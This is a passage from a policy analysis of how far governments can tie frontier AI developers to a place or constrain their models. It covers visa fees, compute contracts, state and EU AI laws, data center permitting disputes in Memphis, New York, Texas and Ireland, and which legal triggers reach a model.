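A government's own policies can also make it harder to keep researchers in the country. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled foreign workers. A federal judge invalidated the fee after 20 states sued (CBS News, *With uncertainty surrounding the H-1B visa fee, some U.S. businesses unsure*). Trump renewed it anyway (Anderson, 2026, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*), until September 21, 2027 (Sen, 2026, *Trump renews $100,000 H-1B fee for another year, targets layoffs*). The administration has also proposed a separate fee of more than $103,000, which an economist at the Wharton business school warned could push jobs overseas (Osmonbekov, 2026, *The Trump administration proposes $103,000 fee for H1-B visas*).

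A frontier developer can afford the $100,000 H-1B visa fee. Paying it for a thousand researchers would cost $100 million, about 1% of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. The best-known researchers can also apply for the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability, which the fee doesn't cover. Delays and uncertainty may do more harm, since money can't remove them. *H-1B Visa Workers are Fed Up and Abandoning American Tech Jobs* (Bramwell, 2026) describes staff at Google and IBM who have left the country because of the fees and the waiting. These individual cases at large employers don't show how many frontier researchers have left.

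Foreign offices let a developer employ people who can't get a visa or don't want to move. DeepMind opened a research laboratory in Singapore in November 2025. A developer can evidently open and lose a small research office quickly. OpenAI hired three DeepMind researchers in Zurich in December 2024 and set up an office there around them, but Meta hired all three within about six months.

Much of the hiring abroad is for sales. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that 48% of Anthropic's open sales positions and 45% of OpenAI's were outside the United States in early March 2026, mostly in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Postings show planned hiring rather than current staff, but the companies seem to be planning to follow their customers. Research stays close to head office in at least some cases. A recruiting job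 at OpenAI's San Francisco research office was closed to remote applicants and came with help to relocate. Even the Chinese developer MiniMax had 16 openings in San Francisco, according to Epoch AI.

### Where the money comes from

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2% of US GDP. They put the world total at almost $1 trillion. Quartz (2026) gives a similar range of $600 billion to $700 billion for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, up from $413 billion in 2025 and $224 billion in 2024. Some of the American companies' spending pays for data centers abroad.

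Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to Fortune (2026). These figures exclude state funding, which matters more in China.

So far, developers have mostly raised foreign capital without relocating. According to Stanford HAI, the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX is a partner in Stargate, along with OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. Most of Stargate's sites are in the United States. Anthropic has taken money from Abu Dhabi and Qatar without moving its head office from San Francisco. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that Gulf states now offer energy as well as capital to attract data centers. A state that offers both can make its investment conditional on building there, which a state offering only money usually can't do. Abu Dhabi is also building up its own research. AI World lists its Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial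 Intelligence, founded in 2019, among the institutions outside China and the United States that stood out at NeurIPS in 2025.

Access to capital therefore gives a government little power to keep a developer from leaving. A company with good researchers and enough computing power could raise American capital from an office in Zurich. It would have much more trouble if it also lost access to American customers, because investors are paying for future sales.

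### What Anthropic's $895 billion ties it to

In November 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic's securities filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the company's spending on these at close to $40 billion a year, based on the third quarter. At that rate, spending the full sum would take 22 years. The total shows how much Anthropic expects to grow, but how firmly the company is tied to any state or country depends on the terms of each contract.

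| Commitment | Example | Tied to | What leaving would involve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud capacity with no named site | A multi-year contract with a large cloud company | Supplier | Using another of the supplier's sites, if one has room |
| Capacity at a named site | Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX for the Colossus sites | Place, but only for 90 days | About three months of fees |
| Purpose-built data centers | Anthropic's $50 billion plan with Fluidstack for sites in Texas and New York | Place | Paying the remaining rent or finding another tenant |
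| Grid capacity | A large new connection in Virginia | Place | Continued payments by whoever signed for the power |
| Chips ordered in advance | A multi-year order for Google's TPUs | Supplier | Sending them elsewhere, with an export license if needed |

Virginia's electricity rules tie large customers strongly to the state. In November 2025, regulators there approved a new class of rates that makes these customers pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they contract for, according to Quartz. But the customer is usually the data center's owner, so the rule affects a tenant only through its lease.

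A commitment to a supplier does less to keep a developer in one place. If Anthropic owes Amazon $10 billion for computing, it can in principle use that computing in Indiana or in another country, as long as the contract allows it and Amazon has the chips. Such contracts therefore give a state like Indiana little leverage. They give the federal government quite a lot, because Anthropic's main suppliers, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, are American companies, and Anthropic can't easily escape American authority by moving its computing abroad.

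Large fixed payments also make interruptions more dangerous. A developer that has to pay for computing whether or not it uses it would still owe the money if it lost its income because of a shutdown or a government ban on selling a model. Fortune reported that Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 despite revenue of $17 billion, so it would have little spare income to cover a long interruption.

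### What a stock listing requires

A company that lists its shares in the United States must publish audited accounts, file quarterly and annual reports, and disclose the main risks to its business. Investors can sue if it misleads them. These rules do not require it to keep its offices, staff or computing in the country. TSMC and ASML are both listed in New York, but TSMC is based in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands.

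Tax law does more than the listing to discourage an American company from moving its legal home. If the company places itself under a new foreign parent and its old shareholders end up with at least 80% of that parent, the United States generally taxes the parent as an American company unless the group does substantial business in the new country. Moving valuable intellectual property, which for a frontier developer presumably includes model weights, to a foreign subsidiary can also trigger tax.

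Public shareholders could do little to make Anthropic stay or leave. According to Fortune's description of the company's October filing, a trust elects most of the board, and a single share held through the co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else. But a stock market listing makes threats to leave easier to check. If a company told legislators that a bill would force it to leave, but told investors that the same bill was a minor compliance cost, it would have to explain the difference, possibly in court.

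### California

OpenAI's Jason Kwon predicted that SB 1047 would drive companies out of California, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so the prediction was never tested. Newsom mentioned in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his main objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their use was.

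A year later, Newsom signed the lighter SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. The law took effect in January 2026, and none of the frontier developers based in the state has moved its head office because of it. CBRE found that the Bay Area gained more than 20,000 AI specialists in the year to mid-2026, the most of any American area along with New York. Other tech jobs were disappearing at the same time. The Next Web's *New York has more tech workers than San Francisco* reports that the Bay Area lost 23,900 tech jobs in total between 2022 and 2025. Most of that loss came before SB 53 existed, which weakens any claim that regulation caused it.

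California got one developer to promise to stay. In September 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving the state if officials blocked the company's plan to restructure its for-profit business. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave. The company had begun as a charity, so it needed the state attorney general, Rob Bonta, who oversees charities, to let the plan go ahead. That legal authority, rather than control over data centers, gave Bonta his leverage. In October, he allowed the plan and announced that OpenAI had made safety commitments and agreed to remain in California.

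### New York

When the AI Alliance warned in 2025 that developers might leave New York, the RAISE Act was still a bill with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's SB 53 and to cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

The law's main duties begin in January 2027, so companies have not yet had to comply with them. Meanwhile, the New York area has gained more than 20,000 AI specialists in a year and overtaken the Bay Area in total tech workers, with 394,300 to 375,730. Few of these people work for the frontier developers the law covers. The state had few such developers to lose, and none of the largest has its head office there.

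### The European Union

In May 2023, while the European Parliament was working on the AI Act, OpenAI's Sam Altman said in London that the company would try to comply but that if it couldn't, "we'll cease operating" in Europe. Two days later, he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. In June, more than 150 executives from companies such as Airbus, Renault and Siemens predicted in an open letter that innovative companies would move their activities abroad.

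Lobbying worked better than the threat, or at least had a longer-lasting effect. Time reported that OpenAI had urged European officials not to treat all general-purpose models as high-risk systems, and the text Parliament approved in June did not treat them all that way. The final Act took effect in stages from August 2024, with duties for developers of general-purpose models starting a year later.

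OpenAI has since opened offices in Dublin, Paris, Brussels and Munich. In March 2026, 21% of its open sales positions and 29% of Anthropic's were in Europe, and Mistral was still expanding from Paris. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models but stayed in the market, choosing what Hirschman called voice over exit.

### Withheld products

Several companies did keep products out of the European Union for a time.

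| Product | What happened in the EU | Rule at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Launched in July 2023, two months after its release in most of the world | Data protection law |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | From 2024, Meta's license excluded people and companies based in the EU | Data protection law, according to Meta |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in March 2025, five months after the United States | Digital Markets Act, according to Apple |

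The AI Act's safety duties caused none of these delays. Google's delay followed questions from Ireland's data protection regulator. Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, and Axios reported that the company's difficulty was using Europeans' data for training.

Withholding a product also did not move development elsewhere. When Meta announced its decision in July 2024, it had a large AI laboratory in Paris whose researchers had helped create the first Llama model. Europeans could therefore work on Meta's models in Paris, although local companies could not license some of them.

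A regulator should take this kind of threat more seriously than a threat to relocate, because companies have carried it out. Doing so loses them sales, but they can reverse the decision in a day and don't need to find another gigawatt of power. The threat works best against small markets. Google and Apple both launched in the EU within months, which suggests they did not want to give up hundreds of millions of customers for long.

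### Why staying proves little

Companies or their allies predicted an exodus from California, New York and the European Union, but it didn't happen. This is only limited evidence against such predictions, because each government dropped or softened the rule first. Even a developer that could leave easily will stay if a rule imposes very little burden.

An example with invented numbers shows how little one can learn from this. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be stuck or mobile. Under a rule that is cheap to comply with, 99% of stuck developers would stay, and so would 97% of mobile ones. Seeing the developer stay then raises the probability that it is stuck from 50% to only 50.5%. If the rule were so expensive that only 20% of mobile developers would stay, seeing it stay would raise the probability to 83%. SB 53 is much closer to the cheap rule.

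SB 53 has also been in force for only eleven months, less than half the time it usually takes to open a new data center. If a developer had reacted to the law by planning its next site in another country, hardly anyone outside the company would know yet.

The cases are better evidence about the forecasts. Despite its warnings, OpenAI grew in both California and Europe once the rules were milder. It may have been bargaining, or it may have sincerely believed that the original rules would have been intolerable.

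### Companies and people who did leave

Some companies have left, mostly when moving was cheap or they had a lot at stake. In July 2024, Elon Musk announced that SpaceX would move its head office from California to Texas, citing a California law on schools and students' gender identity. A month later, he publicly supported SB 1047. SpaceX now owns xAI, so a frontier developer belongs to a company that left California, but AI regulation was not the stated reason for the move.

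Wealthy individuals have reacted to taxes. Business Insider reported that companies linked to Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, filed to leave California shortly before January 1, 2026, the date a proposed tax on billionaires would have used to determine residency. Google itself stayed. Page could save a fortune by changing some registrations and an address, while moving a laboratory to avoid writing a safety report would take much more effort and save much less.

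The clearest case of an AI company changing countries is Manus, which makes software agents. In mid-2025, after raising money from the American venture capital firm Benchmark, it moved its head office from China to Singapore. It reportedly took about 40 core technical staff and laid off most of the others in China. Manus could move within months because it built its product on other companies' models, including Anthropic's, and didn't need a large computing cluster of its own.

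Moving out of China did not fully free Manus from Chinese government oversight. When Meta agreed to buy the company in December 2025, China's commerce ministry announced a review of whether the relocation and sale complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and foreign investment.

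## Local cases: limits on land, grid connections and on-site power

Companies have rarely had to act on their threats to leave over AI laws. But officials who issue air permits and grid connections regularly delay data centers or attach conditions to them, and the company then has to comply, fight or build somewhere else. In four recent cases, the officials had these powers:

| Place | Authority | Power |
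|---|---|---|
| Memphis and Southaven | County and state air regulators, with a federal court | Air permits for gas turbines |
| New York | Governor and state environmental agency | State environmental permits |
| Texas | Utility commission and grid operator | Approval of grid connections, and disconnection in an emergency |
| Ireland | National energy regulator and grid operator | Grid connections |

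### Gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, the part of SpaceX that trains the Grok models, brought gas turbines to both Colossus sites because the grid could not supply enough power in time. The Southern Environmental Law Center accuses it of installing at least 35 turbines at the Colossus site without permits, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). In July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department permitted 15 turbines at Colossus 1, about a year after the data center started running.

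Colossus 2 is also in Memphis, but its main power plant burns gas across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, as Gaffney describes in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. Mississippi's environmental regulator therefore had considerable authority over a data center in Tennessee, but at first it declined to use it. In July 2025 it told xAI that the turbines needed no permit because each was "mobile", since it sat on a trailer, and would stay for less than 12 months, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. Plaintiffs who later sued replied that each turbine weighs 200,000 pounds and is more than 100 feet long, Bloomberg Government reported in *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down Gas* (2026).

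In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency confirmed that large gas turbines like these need permits, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*. In March the Mississippi regulator issued a permit for a plant where xAI planned to run 41 turbines, according to the NAACP (2026), a civil rights organization that opposed the decision.

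The NAACP sued in April under a provision of the Clean Air Act that lets private citizens enforce it. The lawsuit covers at least 27 turbines installed between August and December 2025, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW. The NAACP says they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the 250 tons at which a new plant faces a full federal review.

The company kept adding turbines. It had 57 by mid-May, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. Regulators' emails cited in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number without permits at 59. Gaffney reports that regulators counted 69 by July, with a total capacity of about 1,775 MW.

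In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that shutting down the plant would threaten AI innovation and national security. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told the court that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. On October 19 Judge Debra Brown ruled that the government could join the case but could not end it on its own authority, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). On October 30 she rejected the company's motion to dismiss, holding that the turbines are not mobile sources and that the state regulator's view did not bind the court.

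Neither ruling decided whether xAI broke the law or stopped any turbines. In May, the NAACP had asked for an emergency order to halt the unpermitted pollution while the case continued. The project has not stopped or moved so far, and it grew while the case was in court.

The possible fines are smaller than the revenue the turbines could support, which helps explain why the company did not wait. The NAACP seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted one violation for each of the 27 turbines and imposed the maximum, the company would owe about $1.2 billion a year. Gaffney cites an estimate by Cleanview that AI data centers can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, so 495 MW could support revenue of $5 billion to $6 billion. An order to switch off the turbines would therefore cost the company far more than the fines. Mississippi's governor wrote in support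 of xAI and cited about $20 billion of investment, according to International Business Times UK.

### New York's pause

On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62, which Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) described as the first statewide data center moratorium. It applies to data centers that use or could use at least 50 MW. The state's Department of Environmental Conservation must stop processing discretionary permits, such as those for air, water and wetlands, unless it had already judged the application complete. The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service has studied the effects of data centers on energy, water, air, noise and disadvantaged communities.

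The order sets no deadline for the study, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) points out, although news reports described a pause of up to a year. The firm also notes that the order does not affect local permits, so a project that needs no discretionary state permit can continue. It lists several unsettled legal questions, including whether the governor has the authority to suspend permits in this way.

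DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) describes some of the conditions that may replace the pause. The state could require data centers to pay part of the cost of grid upgrades in advance, cut their power use when supply is tight, support new clean energy and contribute to an insurance pool. Hochul also told the state's development agency to help towns negotiate benefits such as local hiring and community funds.

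Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) reported that much of the $10 billion was for projects in early planning. Epoch AI estimates that data centers cost $38 billion per gigawatt, including chips, so $10 billion would pay for about 260 MW. If the $10 billion covers only buildings, land and utility works, it would pay for about 770 MW. Both figures are far below the nearly 12 GW of data center requests in the state's grid queue, which suggests that most of those requests were never close to construction.

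Business groups said the order could hurt the state (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*). But New York had less to lose than most states. It was never a leading data center market, which Bisnow attributes partly to its commercial electricity rates, the second highest in North America. The order may delay the planned expansion of Lake Mariner, Anthropic's likely site in the state, depending on which state permits the project still needed in July.

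The legislature had passed a stricter bill in June that would impose a one-year moratorium on permits for data centers above 20 MW (New York State Senate, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*). The bill had not yet reached Hochul in early December (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*). The law firm Hodgson Russ expects a veto.

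Five months is too short to tell whether any company has moved a project out of New York because of the pause. A developer with an early plan and no equipment on the site could move quietly and at little cost.

### Disconnection in Texas

Texas has the most data centers in Epoch AI's database. Its Senate Bill 6, in force since June 2025, lets the state's grid operator, ERCOT, disconnect data centers during a grid emergency. Plans to connect a new user of 75 MW or more directly to an existing power plant also need approval from the Public Utility Commission, which can deny them or attach conditions under a rule published in the Texas Register (2026).

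The first test came from Crusoe, which built OpenAI's Abilene site. It wanted to put a 260 MW AI data center, developed with Google, next to a 265.5 MW wind farm in Armstrong County. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* describes the dispute. Crusoe already had permission for another data center of about the same size behind the same grid connection, and an earlier commission order required that one to switch off in an emergency. ERCOT wanted the new one to switch off too, bringing the total load to be switched off to 525.5 MW, about twice what the wind farm can produce.

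The companies called this double-counting. The commission sided with ERCOT in July 2026, because if only one data center switched off, the other would use the wind power and none would reach the grid. The commission also rejected Crusoe's argument that sudden shutdowns damage servers and can cause data loss. It treated those risks as something the company had chosen to accept in return for a faster connection.

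The new data center is going ahead at its planned site, but it must be able to cut its whole load within 30 minutes, without compensation. According to Utility Dive, a physical breaker will disconnect it if necessary. The companies won one small concession, an hour's warning "when practicable". The conditions will still apply if the site is sold, and the commission will review them after three to five years.

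Tough rules have not visibly reduced demand for grid connections in Texas. Brown, Gerbas and Irvin (2025) report that requests from large users rose from 56 GW to 205 GW in the year to October 2025, and that data centers made up 70% of the 205 GW. Requests had passed 233 GW by mid-2026. Many are probably speculative, and most came before the commission had written the detailed rules.

A draft rule would make speculation more expensive. According to Mondaq's summary, a company that withdraws would first lose the part of its deposit needed to cover utility costs, then 80% of the remainder. With a $50 million deposit and $10 million in costs, it would get back $8 million. To recover the full deposit, a company would have to run at its contracted peak demand for five years. The rule would therefore make it more expensive to leave Texas, even before a company had finished its building.

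Data centers could face delays even in Texas, the most popular state for them. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the queue for a grid connection, partly because some had not answered a state survey on water and power use. Each must disclose its owners, tax breaks, water needs and power supply. ERCOT postponed the next phase of its new process for studying large connections until the audit is complete.

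ERCOT can disconnect only sites that use the grid. White & Case suggests that the 30-minute rule may encourage data centers that run entirely on their own power, like the OpenAI site in Shackelford County. But a company that burns gas to generate its own power needs an air permit, as xAI found in Southaven.

### Ireland

Data centers' share of Ireland's metered electricity use rose from 5% in 2015 to 21% in 2023, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. Many of the data centers are around Dublin, where the grid is under the most strain. In November 2021 the national energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, told grid companies to judge new applications by whether the location had spare capacity, whether the data center would bring its own generation, and whether it could cut its electricity use on request. The grid operator, EirGrid, then indicated that it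 did not expect to connect more data centers in the Dublin area before 2028.

This was never a formal ban, and companies kept building under contracts they already had. Data centers' share of electricity use reached 22% in 2024. Some developers turned to the gas network to avoid waiting for a grid connection, but the government said in 2022 that data centers running mainly on their own fossil fuels would not fit national policy. In August 2024, South Dublin County Council refused permission for another Google data center, citing a lack of grid capacity and on-site renewable power.

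The regulator replaced the case-by-case approach with fixed conditions in December 2025. A large new data center must provide generation or batteries, on site or nearby, that match the capacity it requests from the grid. After a six-year transition, it must also meet 80% of its annual demand with new renewable power generated in Ireland.

Reaching this point took four years, which suggests that New York's study could also take longer than the year that news reports mentioned. The Irish case is weaker evidence about frontier developers, because most of the country's data centers do ordinary cloud work that companies can also do from Frankfurt or Madrid. There is no public count of the projects that went to those cities instead.

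### State bills and blocked projects

New York and Texas are part of a broader change in American state politics. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) reviews 473 data center bills from the 2026 sessions of Congress and the state legislatures. About 11% would create or increase incentives for building, compared with 32% of the 308 bills in a review a year earlier. By the end of July, legislatures had enacted or adopted 47 of the bills. Sixteen of these imposed new regulations, nine cut existing incentives, and twelve called for studies or data collection. Bernard tracks the bills for an environmental justice group that helps communities fight industrial pollution, but a modest bias in sorting them would not reverse the trend.

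Existing projects can also make a government more cautious about restricting data centers. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it had no exemption for a data center already under contract, according to Good Good Good's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul establishes the nation's first statewide moratorium*. The company's commitment protected it in this case, whereas Vernon's theory of the obsolescing bargain would predict a tougher government once a company has committed.

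The best-known count of blocked projects comes from Data Center Watch, run by the AI security firm 10a Labs. It found that local opposition had blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion by March 2025, and that a further $98 billion was blocked or delayed in the next three months. These totals combine canceled projects with ones that may only open late, and they are based on the values developers announce.

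Heatmap Pro, which sells data on local opposition, made a narrower count that is more useful here. It found at least 25 projects, totaling 4.7 GW of demand, that were canceled after local opposition in 2025. That is roughly five times the capacity of the New Carlisle site but only about 3% of the power requested for data centers in Texas alone. Neither count shows how many of the companies built the same capacity elsewhere, and both predate New York's order.

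### Does scarce power give a state much leverage?

These cases may show that a host with power to offer can demand a great deal. Texas is the strongest example, because the commission imposed terms that the companies had fought and the project still went ahead.

The Texas terms would cost a company less than they seem to, however. By the Carnegie researchers' figures, a 260 MW site would earn about $17 million a day when its chips are new, and opening a year late would cost it about $1.4 billion. The site would therefore lose as much from about 80 days of shutdown as from a year's delay, not counting damage to servers, and grid emergencies usually last hours. A company that can connect a year earlier in Texas should readily accept the 30-minute rule, or a safety rule of similar cost.

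Opponents of state AI rules could reply that builders will choose another state, so only a national government or a group of states acting together can constrain them. New York's experience is consistent with this, since the state was already losing projects to places with cheaper power. A coordinated effort would also have to include many states. Texas, Ohio and Virginia, the three leading states, have 29 of the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks, so an agreement among them would leave out more than two-thirds of the sites.

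The shift Bernard describes leaves companies fewer easy alternatives, even without any agreement between states. A company that dislikes New York's pause may face an audit in Texas and a new law in another state. But these rules differ, and a company with plans in several states needs approval from only one.

The federal government could remove that choice, but the Southaven case suggests it may not want to. There, it used its authority to defend the power plant, and a private organization kept the case going. National authority is also limited. Ireland's regulator covers the whole country, but a cloud company can still build elsewhere in the European Union.

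When a rule applies only at one site, a developer's ability to choose another state seems to matter more than the shortage of power. A state can keep a developer that badly needs its next grid connection there, as Texas did with Crusoe, but it cannot stop the developer from doing the regulated work at another site, and the largest developers have several.

### Conditions on the models

The officials in these four cases asked about emissions, noise, water, electricity, jobs and costs to other customers. None of the conditions concerned what a model could do or whether its developer had tested it. Bernard found that opposition to AI itself motivates some activists but is almost entirely absent from state data center bills. In Congress, by contrast, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would tie the end of a national moratorium to AI safety laws.

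The size thresholds also reflect a data center's effect on the grid rather than the risk from a model trained there. New York's order doesn't cover a data center that draws 49 MW. If cooling and other overheads use a sixth of that power, the data center's chips could still complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 40 days. That run would be larger than those behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models. In a data center just under the legislature's 20 MW limit, the same run would take a little over three months.

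The officials involved could not have judged a model anyway. Air regulators can measure exhaust, and ERCOT's engineers can predict how the grid responds when 260 MW disappears, but neither group has reason to employ people who test AI systems. The officials often do not deal with the developer either. During the Texas case, Crusoe transferred the new data center to a separate company, Ensign, partly to isolate its legal and financial liabilities. An order about a Google model would therefore have gone to a company that had no part in training it.

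The Pentagon's AI chief, whose department had awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, is the only official known to have told the Southaven court about a model's abilities. The testimony, which was meant to keep the turbines running, covered Grok's usefulness but not its safety.

New York comes closest to having both kinds of authority. Its RAISE Act provides for an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee frontier developers, and its Department of Environmental Conservation can delay a data center's permits. Hochul's order does not connect these powers. If a future law did, the office could judge a developer's safety work, and Environmental Conservation could withhold a permit on the office's advice. This would affect only sites that the developer still wanted to build in New York.

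## Legal texts: whether authority over a site reaches the model

Most governments, like New York's, regulate data centers and AI developers under separate laws. A government that hosts a large cluster can use it to control a model only if a law connects the cluster to the model.

### Territory and nationality

International law recognizes several grounds on which a state may claim authority, or jurisdiction. The *territorial principle* lets a state regulate conduct that happens on its territory or has substantial effects there. The *nationality principle* lets it regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act.

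Suppose an American company operates a data center in Malaysia and rents it to a French developer. Malaysia can claim jurisdiction over the site because it is on Malaysian territory, and can inspect it or cut off its power. The United States can claim jurisdiction over the operator because it is an American company, and France can claim jurisdiction over the developer because it is French. If the developer sells its model in Germany, the European Union can also regulate the model because of its effects there. These authorities could give conflicting orders, each with a defensible legal basis.

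In 2013, American prosecutors used a warrant to demand emails that Microsoft stored at a data center in Dublin. Microsoft refused, and in 2016 an appeals court ruled that the law behind the warrant did not apply to data stored abroad. Congress changed the law in 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to hand over data they control, wherever they store it.

The CLOUD Act only covers access to data, so American officials could not use it to make an operator in Malaysia switch off a tenant's training run. Sanctions law comes closer to giving them that power. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. The United States could probably write a similar rule for AI, barring American operators from serving developers that break it.

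*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* notes that a government's control depends not only on its legal claim but also on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and international agreements. The American government can fine the operator's head office and prosecute its executives, but only Malaysia can send police to the building. If Malaysia ordered the local staff to keep the tenant's chips running, the operator would have to break one country's law.

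American operators account for about half of the investment in data centers outside the United States. The study linked American operators, but no Chinese ones, to investment in 26 countries, and found the reverse in eight. A government that builds data centers at home to avoid depending on the United States may still depend on a company that must obey the US government.

### What triggers each law

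Each law applies when something specific happens, such as a company building a data center or selling a model. The table gives the main triggers and their status in December 2026.

| Law | What triggers it | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's permit pause | A data center in the state | 50 MW | In force since July 2026 |
| Texas's rule on sharing a power plant's grid connection | A large new user beside an existing plant | 75 MW | In force |
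| California's SB 53 | A developer's training computing and revenue | 10^26 FLOP, with fuller duties above $500 million a year | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | A developer's training computing and revenue | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million a year | Main duties begin in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, strictest duties for general-purpose models | Placing a model on the EU market | 10^25 FLOP | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
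| US export rules for chips | The chip, its destination and the company using it | About 750 H100s for a foreign data center serving Chinese companies | In force since November 2026 |
| US export rules for models | A letter to a named company | None published | The only known controls ended in June 2026 |

California's and New York's AI laws define a frontier model by the computing used to train it, and neither requires that computing to be in the state. New York's law, the RAISE Act, covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so it covers a model trained in Indiana if the developer offers it to New Yorkers.

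The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if the company has no office there. According to its preamble, developers must respect EU copyright law wherever they train their models. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, whom officials can contact and hold responsible.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed the threshold or will do so. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself, and ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue.

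The reporting duties are less clear than this suggests. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Act defines a "serious incident" for AI systems, meaning models set up for some use, but not for the models themselves.

A large developer that moves will therefore stay under most of these laws. The next table shows what would probably happen to a company that trains in Indiana, has its head office in San Francisco and sells in Europe.

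| What the developer does | Indiana site permits | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | US export law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves its training to Canada | No longer affect the training | Still applies | Still applies | Still applies |
| Moves its head office to Toronto | Still apply | Still applies if it keeps enough business in California | Still applies | Still covers American technology |
| Stops selling in the EU | Still apply | Still applies | No longer covers its new models | Still applies |

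Only the Indiana permits depend on where the computing is. A developer can escape the EU's rules by giving up its European customers.

### Thresholds that models can slip under

A model can also fall outside a law because its training compute is below the law's threshold. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including the later stages of training. California's SB 53 also includes those stages in its threshold, so most of these models would probably not qualify as frontier models under the law. Anthropic still has duties for any model above the threshold, and it can voluntarily apply its safety framework to the others.

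The EU's lower threshold will cover more of them. At the efficiency assumed earlier for large training runs, a developer could do 10^25 FLOP in 100 days with about 1,900 H100-equivalents. With chips like those at OpenAI's Abilene site, the run would need only 1.6 MW. A government that used site size to find such a run would have to inspect a great many ordinary data centers.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) proposes that the law cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. California and New York do part of this by adding a revenue test. A full version would cover everything a large developer builds, which makes sense if training keeps getting cheaper. It would, however, miss a small company with a dangerous model.

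Federal proposals have also focused on developers and models. OpenAI has suggested that Congress adopt the main provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Tech Policy Press describes a bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, that would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems.

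### The cluster duties in SB 1047

California's vetoed SB 1047 contained a link between the computing and the model. It would have applied to anyone operating a cluster with fast internal networking and a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. When a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

- identify the customer and its business purpose,
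- assess whether it intended to train such a model,
- keep records for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request, and
- be able to promptly shut down the computing the customer was using.

The last duty would have given the state something like a shutoff valve, but the operator would have controlled it. The bill didn't limit this duty to clusters in California. Because the state has little frontier computing, the duty would have mattered mainly for companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which do business in California but run their largest clusters elsewhere. They might have challenged California's authority over a data center in Indiana.

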